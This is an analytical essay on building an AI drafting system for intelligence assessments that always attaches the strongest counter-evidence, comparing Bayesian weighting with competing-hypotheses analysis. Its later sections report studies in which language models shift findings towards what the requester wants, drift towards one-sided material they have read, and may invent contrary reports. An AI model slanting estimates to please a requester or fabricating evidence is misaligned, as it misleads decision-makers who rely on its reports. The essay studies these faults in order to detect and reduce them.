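Attaching only the strongest item corrects too little, however. If the minister reads the official's three items and the missing order, and weighs them perfectly, he will put the probability that the government directs the raids at 41%, when the whole file supports 24%. ICD 203 calls both figures "unlikely", but the odds are about 2 to 3 in the first case and 1 to 3 in the second. The official's page has moved the minister towards retaliation, although it contains no false statements.

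The headline estimate should therefore come from the whole file, not just the items on the page. The counter-case should also give the arrests after the missing order. A system could not attach every contrary report from a file of fifty items, and some would be too weak to include. But attaching only the strongest item will leave readers overconfident whenever the evidence against a conclusion consists of several moderate items.

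### ACH on the same file

An analyst using ACH would fill the same matrix with consistency ratings instead of probabilities. If an item with a likelihood of .20 or less under an explanation counts as inconsistent with it, the arrests and the missing order count against direction, the informant's report and the arrests count against toleration, and the congratulations and the informant's report count against loss of control. Each explanation has two items against it, so ACH produces a three-way tie, while Bayes' rule gives toleration a probability of 63%.

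The tie depends on the cut-off, as the number of items against each explanation shows:

| An item is inconsistent if its likelihood is | Directs | Tolerates | Cannot control | ACH favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 or less | 1 | 0 | 1 | Toleration |
| .20 or less | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| .40 or less | 2 | 3 | 2 | Direction and loss of control, equally |

An analyst who defines inconsistency strictly would therefore reach the right answer, while one who defines it loosely would reject that answer first. Heuer left analysts to choose how strict to be. Mandel and colleagues point out that the guides never define consistency, so one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a resemblance between the two.

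A finer scale helps. If a likelihood of .10 or less scores −2 and one between .10 and .20 scores −1, toleration comes out narrowly ahead with −2, against −3 each for direction and loss of control. But the minister still can't tell from the scores whether toleration is slightly or much more likely than direction.

The matrix itself is more useful than the score. At the .20 cut-off, the missing order is the only item inconsistent with direction and consistent with both rivals, so an analyst reading across the rows would pick it out even though the totals are tied. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, makes the related criticism that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson attribute analytic failure to emotion and psychological bias and don't discuss errors in logical inference. The three-way tie is an error of that kind, because even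 an unbiased analyst would get it by counting items without weighing them.

### What the experiments found

In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early comparison of ACH with less formal methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call his result mixed, because ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one of his two problems correctly but not the other.

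Cheikes and colleagues then ran a more demanding test of their own. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience in intelligence analysis, judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Twelve used ACH and twelve did not. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured two of the three explanations, and the later rounds left the third with the least evidence against it. The participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They recognised contrary evidence as contrary but gave it less weight than confirming evidence. ACH reduced this bias only in people without experience in intelligence analysis. With 24 people split into four groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

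The finding about weight matters more for attaching counter-evidence by default than the finding about ACH. If people mostly recognise contrary evidence but give it too little weight, a counter-case that only mentions the arrests may change little, so the drafter also has to say how far the arrests should move the estimate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly chose 25 to receive half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then use it, while the other 25 worked without it. All 50 judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, how common each of 12 characteristics was in it, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these characteristics the man had. The information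 was complete and accurate, so the researchers could calculate that the man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took diagnosticity into account | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates (the sizes of the tribes) | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
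| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The totals vary because the researchers could not code every analyst's written answer on every measure. ACH clearly made the analysts pay attention to diagnosticity, but it did not lead more of them to the right tribe. Random guessing would have been right one time in four, so neither group did well. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts judged the tribes on contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides, which is closer to what Bayes' rule recommends.

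Base rates explain part of the failure. An analyst who ignores the sizes of the tribes but otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the likelihoods that Mandel and colleagues print for this task would choose the Acanda, the smallest tribe, over the Conda, by 36% to 33%. The task therefore penalises any method that leaves out priors, which is fair if real problems have unequal priors, as they usually do. On the figures assumed for Country A, governments tolerate armed groups more often than they command them, so a drafter who ignored base rates would give the requested conclusion too high a starting probability.

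The comparison was also a little harder on ACH than it looks, because Dhami and colleagues told the analysts without ACH to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Those instructions cover much of what a sensible version of ACH would add. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence on whether ACH beats no guidance at all, but its comparison of the full method with a short set of good instructions may be more useful to someone writing instructions for a drafting system.

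Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the same 50 analysts gave after the task, so their paper is not an independent confirmation. Analysts using ACH were better at rating how useful each piece of information was, but the others gave slightly more accurate probabilities, which broke the rules of probability less badly. Statistical correction worked much better than either approach. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to obey those rules, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

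Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a larger sample and vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and two informants rated for reliability. Participants first assigned a probability to each verdict and rating, so the researchers could compare their conclusions with what Bayes' rule implied from those probabilities. ACH gave no advantage on any measure. When two cases had the same structure with the roles reversed, participants using ACH were slightly less consistent between them, although that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

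Both groups also reacted too weakly to the evidence. Their own assumptions implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from an even split, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away. People who are told to weigh evidence as a whole seem to adjust their estimates much less than it warrants, which is another reason to give readers the calculated estimate.

Other experiments have also failed to show that ACH reduces bias. Karvetski and Mandel cite Whitesmith's 2019 test, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them ask six questions from a list of 24, half of which concerned incriminating facts and half exonerating ones. Students preferred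 the exonerating questions whether they had learned about ACH or only about bias in general. Since neither group showed the expected bias, the experiment could hardly show ACH reducing it, and the students also seem not to have applied the method properly.

In 2024 psychologists published two further experiments on parts of the method. The first, with 161 staff and students at a UK university, compared Heuer's layout with plain text and with a matrix turned on its side, so that each hypothesis had a row. People using the turned matrix were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but Heuer's layout showed no such benefit. The second involved 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds of them weighed evidence on both sides without any training in ACH, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as Heuer recommends. When the researchers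 changed how credible the evidence was, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with 33% of those who used only contrary evidence. The 33% figure comes from about nine people, so it is suggestive at best.

### Whether the tests were realistic

Defenders of ACH can reply that these experiments look nothing like intelligence work. The tribe task gave participants four ready-made hypotheses and exact percentages, and explained this perfect information as coming from a prisoner on truth serum. Analysts work with reports that may be false, incomplete or planted, and ACH may help them because the matrix keeps a large amount of material in order. The US primer claims that ACH is highly effective when there is a large amount of data, though Mandel and colleagues note that it cites no evidence for this.

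Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH ought to do better on a well-defined problem than on an ambiguous one. If analysts cannot rate consistency reliably when they have exact probabilities, they seem unlikely to do so with vague reports. Karvetski and Mandel used verbal probabilities and unreliable informants to address the same objection, and they still found no benefit.

Dhami and colleagues' answer is convincing about ACH's scoring but less so about its other steps. The tribe task supplied all the hypotheses and evidence, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they had missed or look for evidence they had not been given. A drafting system that searches with the words of the request is likely to fail at those steps. Cheikes and colleagues came closer to real work with their 60 items and disputed expert testimony, but they too supplied the three explanations.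 None of these studies tested the audit trail that Heuer claimed as an advantage, which lets a colleague see what the analyst considered and how. There is therefore reasonable evidence against the scoring rule but almost none either way on the search for rival hypotheses.

### What the default should borrow

The default should use the competing-hypotheses matrix but not its scoring. Before searching, the drafting system would write down the requested conclusion and at least two rivals, including one that the request does not mention. It would then search the files once for each explanation, using different terms each time, so that the results do not depend only on a search for "Country A directs". For each item it finds, it would estimate how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, which is the question in the UK handbook. The question is a good one, but the handbook then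 instructs analysts to add up their scores, as Dhami and colleagues point out, and this can hide differences between the hypotheses. With the Country A figures, adding the likelihoods gives 2.1 for direction, 2.1 for toleration and 2.0 for loss of control, almost a tie.

Ordinary software should do the multiplication. It can then remove each item in turn, recalculate the estimate, and measure how much the probability of the requested conclusion rises. This is Heuer's sixth step in numerical form. Removing the missing order raises the probability of direction from 24% to 49%, and removing the arrests raises it to 41%, so the missing order is the strongest counter-evidence and the arrests are second. The items whose removal lowers the probability most are the best evidence for the conclusion, which the page should also include when the estimate has fallen.

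Heuer's last step, naming observations that would change the estimate, is also worth keeping. If the drafter names one, such as payments from the interior ministry to the group's commander, the minister knows what to ask the agencies to look for. But the trained analysts in Dhami and colleagues' experiment were no more likely to name signs that would refute their conclusion than signs that would confirm it, so the rule should ask for at least one that would refute it.

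There is some truth in the objection that nobody knows these likelihoods and that a probability of 24% makes guesswork look like measurement. But an analyst who rates an item −1 or −2 is also guessing, and a bad guess is easier to spot when it is stated as a probability that a colleague can dispute. It is also easy to test how much each guess matters. If the chance of finding no order under direction were above about .28 instead of .20, the arrests would replace the missing order as the strongest counter-evidence. With figures this uncertain, the system should not put much trust in the order of the two items, and the counter-case should include both. It is a separate question whether a language model can supply sensible likelihoods, especially for a conclusion it has just been asked to support.

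### Reports with a common origin and unreliable sources

Multiplying likelihoods works only if the items are independent, meaning that if a given explanation is true, learning one item does not change the chance of another. Items in a file are often not independent. Suppose a second informant reports the government's order, but heard of it from the first. If the system counts the two reports separately, the probability of government direction rises from 24% to 44%. If it instead double-counts two newspaper accounts of the same arrests, the probability falls to 11%. An official who wanted a particular conclusion could exploit this by submitting the same story in several forms.

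If anything, ACH makes people more likely to count overlapping evidence twice. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with a third researcher, in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated items as independent. People made this mistake even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. This is probably because the matrix gives each item its own row and prompts the analyst to fill it in.

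The system should group items of evidence by source before it scores them, and give each group one set of likelihoods. Two informants who rely on the same source share one row. The system should also remove a whole group at once when it tests the estimate. If two reports describe the same event, removing only one barely changes the estimate, so a system that removes items one at a time may conclude that neither matters. In Country A, the congratulations and the missing order both come from the listening service, and both would be doubtful if the government knew that its telephones were tapped. With both removed, the probabilities are 30% for direction, 41% for toleration and 29% for loss of control. Toleration still leads, but not by much, and the minister should know how much the estimate depends on one service.

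Unreliable sources need a similar adjustment. Many agencies rate a source with a letter from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged) and its information with a number from 1 (completely credible) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). Karvetski and Mandel asked their participants how likely a claim was to be accurate at three of these ratings, and the average was 83% for A1, 59% for C3 and 44% for F3. They then assumed that an A1 source reports the truth 83% of the time and the opposite otherwise, which gives its report a likelihood ratio of .83 to .17, or nearly 5. The same assumption gives a C3 source a ratio of only about 1.4.

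The informant in Country A has a ratio of 2.5, between the two. If he were a C3 source, the probability that the government directs the raids would drop from 24% to 15%. The same adjustment applies to contrary reports, so an account of the arrests would count for less from a C3 source than from an A1 source, and this could change which item the system puts first. The missing order has no source to rate, but it would be very weak evidence if Country A's officials had started using couriers.

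An agency should set the conversion table itself instead of leaving it to whoever is drafting. The 82 intelligence experts in an unpublished study that Karvetski and Mandel mention put A1 at 93% instead of 83%, which would raise the ratio from about 5 to about 13. The table should give F3 a ratio of 1, so that a report from a source nobody can judge has no effect until someone checks it. Taken literally, the participants' figure of 44% means that such a report counts slightly against whatever it claims, which is surely not what the rating is for. People find it hard to disregard uninformative evidence unaided. Karvetski and Mandel found that participants using ACH gave evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss about 30% of the weight of perfectly reliable evidence.

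The system should also rate each source before it considers which explanation the report favours. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which US Army intelligence analysts usually recognised contradictory reports but gave them less weight than supporting ones, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception. A drafting system that is biased towards the requested conclusion could do the same by finding fault only with the sources of contrary evidence. If the system rates sources in a separate step, without seeing the request, a reviewer can at least check that the border police and the informant were held to the same standard.

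## Whether a language model can argue well against its own draft

Ordinary software can do the arithmetic for the competing-hypotheses matrix, but a language model still has to find the reports, estimate the likelihoods and think of rival explanations. A model that has just written a page arguing that Country A's government directs the raids may do all of this badly. It may pick a weak objection because the official wants a firm conclusion, or favour the reports it has just read. It may miss the best contrary report, invent one, or offer the conventional alternative explanation and overlook an unusual one. These faults have different causes, so telling the model to be objective is unlikely to fix them all.

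### Yielding to the requester

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether models change their findings to suit the person asking. They built a dataset of prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so that by the end the merger had raised prices by about 4.2% on average. They gave the same data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with one of three requests. One asked neutrally for the effect of the merger, and the other two stated that the user wanted to show either that prices rose or that they did not.

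The data never changed, so the estimates should not have changed either. But the best models tended to report a larger effect when the user wanted one, and a much smaller effect when the user wanted none. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request generally shrank their estimates most when the user wanted no effect. Allen and Peterson found the same pattern when they relabelled the hospitals as shops.

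This is awkward for an agency, which would normally choose the model that scores best on tests of ability. The pattern may not last, though. It comes from 14 models made by four companies and could reflect how those companies happened to train what were then their newest products. All four have released newer models since. Allen and Peterson reject the objection that a model asked to show something is only following instructions, because a helpful assistant could present its findings charitably without changing them. That seems right for intelligence work, where the minister sees the estimate but not the request.

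Common tests of sycophancy don't measure whether a model can argue against its own draft. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses three of them. The first counts how often a model drops a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the second counts how often it repeats an opinion the user has stated. The third rates whether its replies reassure the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the premise of the question. The third would catch a draft that accepted the premise of "How does Country A direct the raids?" But an official who simply orders a conclusion states no opinion and never disagrees with the model, so a model could do well on all three tests and still write him a slanted assessment.

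Developers have published more about how their models handle politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help on the same contested topic from opposite political sides. One score measures how often a model served both sides equally well, and another how often its answers acknowledged the opposing view.

| Model | Served both sides equally | Acknowledged the opposing view |
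|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

A model can treat two opposing requests equally by writing two equally one-sided pages, but the defence minister receives only one of them. Acknowledging the opposing view is closer to what the default requires, and even the best model did it in fewer than half of its answers. These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because some of the requests were for persuasive essays, stories or jokes, where few people would expect a counter-argument. But a model could also get credit for a vague "however" without finding the strongest objection.

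Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, and GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on equal treatment 92% of the time. When the two graders disagreed, Claude seems to have given more weight to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Judging the quality of an argument may be harder than judging whether a response contains one.

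Anthropic has since reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 on equal treatment. It also reports that Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5 less politically biased than its earlier models. Both developers were testing their own products, and Anthropic's paired requests dealt mainly with US politics. Still, the results suggest that developers can get models to mention the other side more often, so a drafting system that never does so probably reflects a choice by whoever built it.

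### Leaning towards what it has read

Even a model that ignores the requester's wishes could lean towards the requested conclusion because of the text it has read. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their positions on moral, safety and political questions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on the moral and safety questions. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%. Models changed fewer positions when they searched for material themselves, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

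A model should revise its answer when it learns something, but this becomes a problem when someone has selected what it reads. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving five models three to seven one-sentence arguments on one side of a contested question. When the arguments came in a single paragraph, the share of questions that gpt-oss-120b answered with "yes" rose from 13% to 60%, and Llama 3.3's share rose from 10% to 43%. Most answers across the study did not change.

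Arguments borrowed from other questions had noticeably less effect, and Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the models responded to the content of the arguments rather than trying to please the user. This doesn't quite follow, because relevant arguments also reveal which answer the user wants, while irrelevant ones don't. A model that simply agreed with the user would therefore show the same difference. It hardly matters for a drafting system which explanation is right, because either way a model that has just written a page from the congratulations, the rifles and the informant's report is a poor judge of the missing order's significance.

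### Missing and invented reports

A model cannot attach a report it has not found. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave language models three exercises of the kind analysts train on, in which reports about a hidden plot are mixed with irrelevant ones. They scored each system's selection of relevant reports using F1, which combines the share of relevant reports found with the share of chosen reports that were relevant. The best systems scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.65 on the three exercises. If F1 covers only the relevant reports, a system that marked every report as relevant would score only slightly lower, at 0.76, 0.74 and 0.59.

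The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would almost certainly do better. But finding contrary reports is harder than finding relevant ones. A report that border police arrested three men at a checkpoint may mention neither the government's policy nor the raids, so a search for either would miss it. The missing order is even harder to find because no report contains it. The system has to list in advance what the files should contain if each explanation were true, search for each item, and record which searches find nothing.

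Because the default requires a counter-case every time, it also increases the risk that a model will invent a contrary report when the files contain none. There seems to be no published figure for how often this happens. A minister who discovers even one invented report will have an excuse to ignore every genuine counter-case afterwards. Allowing the model to report that its search found nothing removes much of the pressure to invent one.

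Citations make invented evidence easier to catch. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon 2024), the Belfer Center's report on ICD 203, calls for AI tools to cite the source document for their findings and to put its exact words in quotation marks. Software can then check that the document exists and contains the words. Distortion is harder to check for. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way up a one-way street. A summary that says he drove "evasively" adds an interpretation. Likewise, "Country A is suppressing the group" would greatly exaggerate a few arrests. A second model could compare each sentence with its source, but a person should also read the sources for the counter-case, since there will usually be few of them.

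### The conventional alternative

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested how well models generate explanations. They assembled 988 cases from documents such as accident investigations, reports on computer failures and scientific papers, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons produced a very similar ranking. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those drawn from the original documents, though in safety investigations only Sonnet 4.6's did. The comparisons assessed whether the hypotheses were well supported, varied and useful, not whether they were true.

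Weaker models often proposed only a few familiar explanations even when the facts supported more. For Country A, the familiar rival explanation is toleration. A less familiar one is that a third state buys rifles from corrupt quartermasters in Country A's army and pays the group to start a war between the neighbours. This explains the missing order and the arrests about as well as toleration does, and retaliation would be what the third state wanted. A system that never proposed this explanation would not look for payments from abroad.

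Zhong and colleagues also ran each model with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH and structured brainstorming. On average across the six fields, nine models did better with the techniques and six did worse. Kimi K2.5 gained most, with its share of comparisons won rising from 12% to 21%. Opus 4.6 lost most, falling from 72% to 57%. Strong models were no more likely to benefit than weak ones. Some models worked out several explanations in their notes but dropped most of them from the final answer, which Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression.

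The averages combine tasks on which the techniques had different effects. Most of Opus 4.6's decline came on scientific papers, where the task called for a single hypothesis. In safety investigations, where the model had to explain an event from scattered records, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques. This is modest support for structured prompting on questions like the one about Country A, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of ACH from that of the other techniques. An agency should test its own model with and without them. It can also prevent candidate compression by having software copy every hypothesis from the model's notes into the matrix, so that the model cannot drop one while writing up.

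### Hiding the requested conclusion

The procedure below tries to deal with these faults. It uses several instances of a model, meaning separate conversations that share no text.

1. Fix the evidence set before the system sees the request. A person or a standard form reduces the order to a neutral topic, here the relationship between Country A's government and the group, and the system searches on that topic and on each explanation. The wording of the request then cannot steer the search. The requester may add files, but the system labels them as the requester's.
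2. Give the evidence to a fresh instance that has seen neither the requested conclusion nor the draft, and have it estimate how likely each item would be under each explanation. Without the request it has nobody to please, and without the draft it has no one-sided page to lean towards. Several runs with the items in different orders would reduce any effect of position.
3. Require a source for every item, so that an invented report fails a simple check. For a report this means its number and exact words. For missing evidence it means a record of the search: which intercepts, which months and which terms.
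4. Ask the drafting instance for a second assessment that reaches the opposite conclusion, and compare the two counter-cases. This tests whether the requester's wishes are still affecting the text.

The instance in step 2 can fill in the whole matrix without being given the conclusion the official ordered. Software then uses arithmetic to find the item that counts most against that conclusion. The drafting instance only has to put that objection into words, so the system doesn't have to argue against its own draft.

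In Allen and Peterson's experiment, models given identical data still reached different estimates, so fixing the evidence is not enough. The experiment also gives some reason to trust a blind reader. Before GPT-5.2 extracted the findings from each response, Allen and Peterson removed the names of the models and anything that revealed the request. In a sample of 46 responses, the effect sizes a human coder recorded were within one percentage point of GPT-5.2's more than 97% of the time.

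However, estimating a likelihood is harder than extracting a number from a text, and hiding the request does not correct a bad estimate. Repeated runs can at least show how much the estimates vary. If the estimated chance of finding no order under direction ranged from .15 to .35 across runs, the missing order would rank first in some runs and the arrests in others, and the page should present the two as roughly equal. Instances of one model also tend to share the same gaps, so a model from another developer should do some of the runs.

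### Reversing the request in Country A

Suppose the system has fixed the file of five items, and the agency asks the drafting instance for three assessments, one for each explanation. Software removes each item in turn, as before, to find the strongest counter-evidence to each assessment.

| Requested conclusion | Probability on the whole file | Strongest counter-evidence | Probability without that item |
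|---|---|---|---|
| Government directs the raids | 24% | E5, the missing order | 49% |
| Government tolerates them | 63% | E3, the informant's report of an order | 74% |
| Government cannot control the group | 13% | E1, the congratulations | 40% |

An assessment requested for "directs" should therefore include E5, the missing order, and one requested for "tolerates" should include E3. E3 is the only item that counts against toleration overall, because removing any other item lowers the probability of toleration. The missing order is the best evidence for toleration, which would fall from 63% to 43% without it. An assessment requested for "tolerates" should therefore lead with the missing order, even though an assessment requested for "directs" must concede it.

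Suppose the counter-case in the "directs" draft mentions only that reporting on the group is incomplete, while the "tolerates" draft opens with 18 months of intercepts that contain no order. A reviewer who reads both can see that the system had the intercepts and left them out where the requester would not have welcomed them. The reviewer can also compare the estimates. All three drafts should put direction at 24% and toleration at 63%, whichever conclusion the agency requested, and any difference between them shows the influence of the request.

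Because there are three explanations, a point that supports one draft won't always appear as a concession in another. The congratulations favour direction over toleration by 1.5 to 1, but they also raise the probability of toleration because they count so heavily against loss of control. A reviewer should therefore compare the leading item in each counter-case with the calculated one.

Language models also give different answers to the same request, so a single pair of drafts may differ by chance. For this reason, Allen and Peterson ran most of their models 30 times on each request. If E5 appeared in nine of ten "tolerates" drafts but three of ten "directs" drafts, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. An agency could run a repeated test whenever it installs or updates a model, and compare one pair of drafts for each important assessment.

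The comparison cannot detect a fault that affects every draft. If the system never searched for an order, none of the drafts will mention that one is missing, and all of them will wrongly rate direction the most likely explanation, at 49%. To catch this, the agency would need to test the search separately, on files whose relevant contents are already known.

### Whether dissent should stay with people

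In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, proposed that agencies emphasise or enforce mandates that keep human thinking at the centre of dissent, devil's advocacy (arguing against the prevailing view) and alternative analysis. The proposal is based partly on concern about automation bias. Models may also push everyone towards mainstream interpretations, and junior analysts may lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

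The worry about mainstream interpretations fits the finding that weaker models propose only familiar explanations. But people are not obviously better placed to dissent. The participants in Cheikes and colleagues' experiment recognised contrary evidence but gave it too little weight, and some US analysts reportedly avoid judgements that the White House would dislike, whereas a model has no job to lose. Human devil's advocates also can't keep up if machines produce many more drafts than analysts did, and a duty that nobody has time for will probably become a formality. The proposal also rests on argument rather than experiment, and nobody has shown that human dissent catches more errors than a blind model would.

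The two approaches are compatible if "human-centred" means that people remain responsible for the dissent but need not do all the searching themselves. McMahon similarly holds that the human analyst must stay accountable for the assessment while the tool offers plausible alternatives and explains why each is weaker. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that divides the work this way. In one scenario, an intelligence analyst writes two competing five-year judgements and uses the tool to evaluate both against the same documents. *GroundWork* evaluates the tool only through such scenarios and expert feedback, so it is still unknown whether the tool makes judgements more accurate.

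The hardest objection to answer is that if the system always supplies the counter-case, analysts may stop looking for contrary evidence and lose the ability to tell a strong objection from a weak one. An easy precaution would be to have the analyst write down the strongest piece of contrary evidence before seeing the system's choice. If they match, the reviewer can be a little more confident. If not, the analyst may have made a mistake or may know something that isn't in the files, such as that Country A's officials have switched to couriers.

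## Giving the counter-evidence its proper weight and avoiding false balance

Even a conclusion that is almost certainly right usually has some evidence against it. A system that must always attach the strongest counter-evidence will attach objections to well-founded conclusions as well as doubtful ones, and if the objections all look alike, the reader cannot tell a serious one from a trivial one. The result is false balance, where a weak case and a strong one are presented as about equal. Media critics often complain of it in news reports that quote one climate scientist and one person who denies that people are warming the climate, although nearly all climate scientists agree that people are.

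An unconditional rule to attach counter-evidence prevents a drafting system from deciding, as a journalist can, that a question has no second side worth quoting. A language model can also write a fluent paragraph in favour of almost anything. Badly worded instructions can make this worse. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), which proposes ways to protect AI systems from one-sided source documents, includes a prompt telling the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. The prompt sensibly warns against trusting a document because it is long or forceful, but "equally" is ambiguous. A drafter should search equally hard on both sides and judge the evidence by the same standards, but give each item only the weight its likelihood ratio warrants.

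### How opposing comments affect readers

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against, one only claims for, and one was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of the balanced article were also less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children.

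These readers had little to go on except the article, so seeing one claim each way gave them some reason to think that experts were split. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, removed that reason by telling every participant how many experts took each side. In his second study, 402 Americans recruited online each read a statement on which a panel of leading economists had voted. On some statements the panel mostly agreed. For example, 93% accepted and 2% rejected the claim that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. On others, such as the effect of the minimum wage on jobs, it was split. Half the participants saw only the percentages. The others also read a short comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and were told how Koehler had chosen the comments.

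The percentages already showed how far the panel agreed, so the comments should not have changed anyone's view of that. But on the statements with strong consensus, people who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement and were less inclined to think there was enough to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference. The distortion was weakest, and not statistically significant, when Koehler asked for a concrete prediction of how many of 20 more economists would agree.

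In three earlier experiments, about 800 people estimated the overall scores of ten films from counts of good, mixed and bad reviews. Those who also read extracts from the best and worst reviews separated good films from mediocre ones less sharply. The effect was small to moderate (0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations), and it was largest when participants had to rate each extract and therefore had to read it. Those who read the extracts scored the good films only 1.6 to 4.9 points lower out of 100. But in the one experiment that asked about the critics in general, they rated the critics' agreement more than a standard deviation lower. An agency that attaches a counter-case to every assessment may also come to look divided or unsure, even if readers take each estimate roughly as intended.

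Under the default, the defence minister is in much the same position as Koehler's participants. The headline figure of 24% for government direction already reflects the missing order, just as the percentages already included the dissenting economist. If the minister reads about the missing order and cuts the odds again by the same proportion, he will end up at about 9%.

Koehler suggests several reasons for the effect. People are bad at allowing for how an example was selected, even when they know how it was done. Two opposing comments may also suggest a two-way split, which pulls estimates towards the middle, or the conflict may make people generally doubtful. He did not design his studies to separate these explanations.

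### Telling readers how much it counts

The usual remedy in journalism is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested it in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered people's perception of expert consensus, even when presented alongside the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and on some measures moved closer to the consensus.

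Imundo and Rapp's result is probably compatible with Koehler's, even though Koehler's participants had exact percentages and were still misled, because the two studies make different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp's result suggests that stating the weight can make up for the harm a contrarian does. Koehler's suggests that readers who get both the weight and the opposing comments still see less consensus than readers who get the weight alone. A counter-case would then do some harm even when the drafter words it well, and the drafter has to keep that harm in proportion to what the reader gains.

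Surrounding a weak objection with more supporting material doesn't seem to reduce its influence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 German students a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three speakers on each side or five advocates of vaccination and one denier. The denier damaged support for vaccination in all three experiments, and there was no reliable evidence that the five-to-one majority reduced the damage, even when all five advocates spoke. In the two larger experiments, about four in five students remembered the exact number of speakers on each side, so most had noticed the majority but not given it much weight.

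A short warning helped. Before the debate, some students read a general explanation of false balance that did not say whether the debate suffered from it. In both experiments that used the warning, it reduced the damage to students' confidence in the vaccine and their intention to have it, though the effects were small. It reliably protected their general attitude in only one. A drafting system could print a similar line: *This system looks for counter-evidence to every judgement, so a counter-case does not by itself mean that the judgement is in doubt.* The line would be easy to add, but readers who see it on every page will probably stop noticing it.

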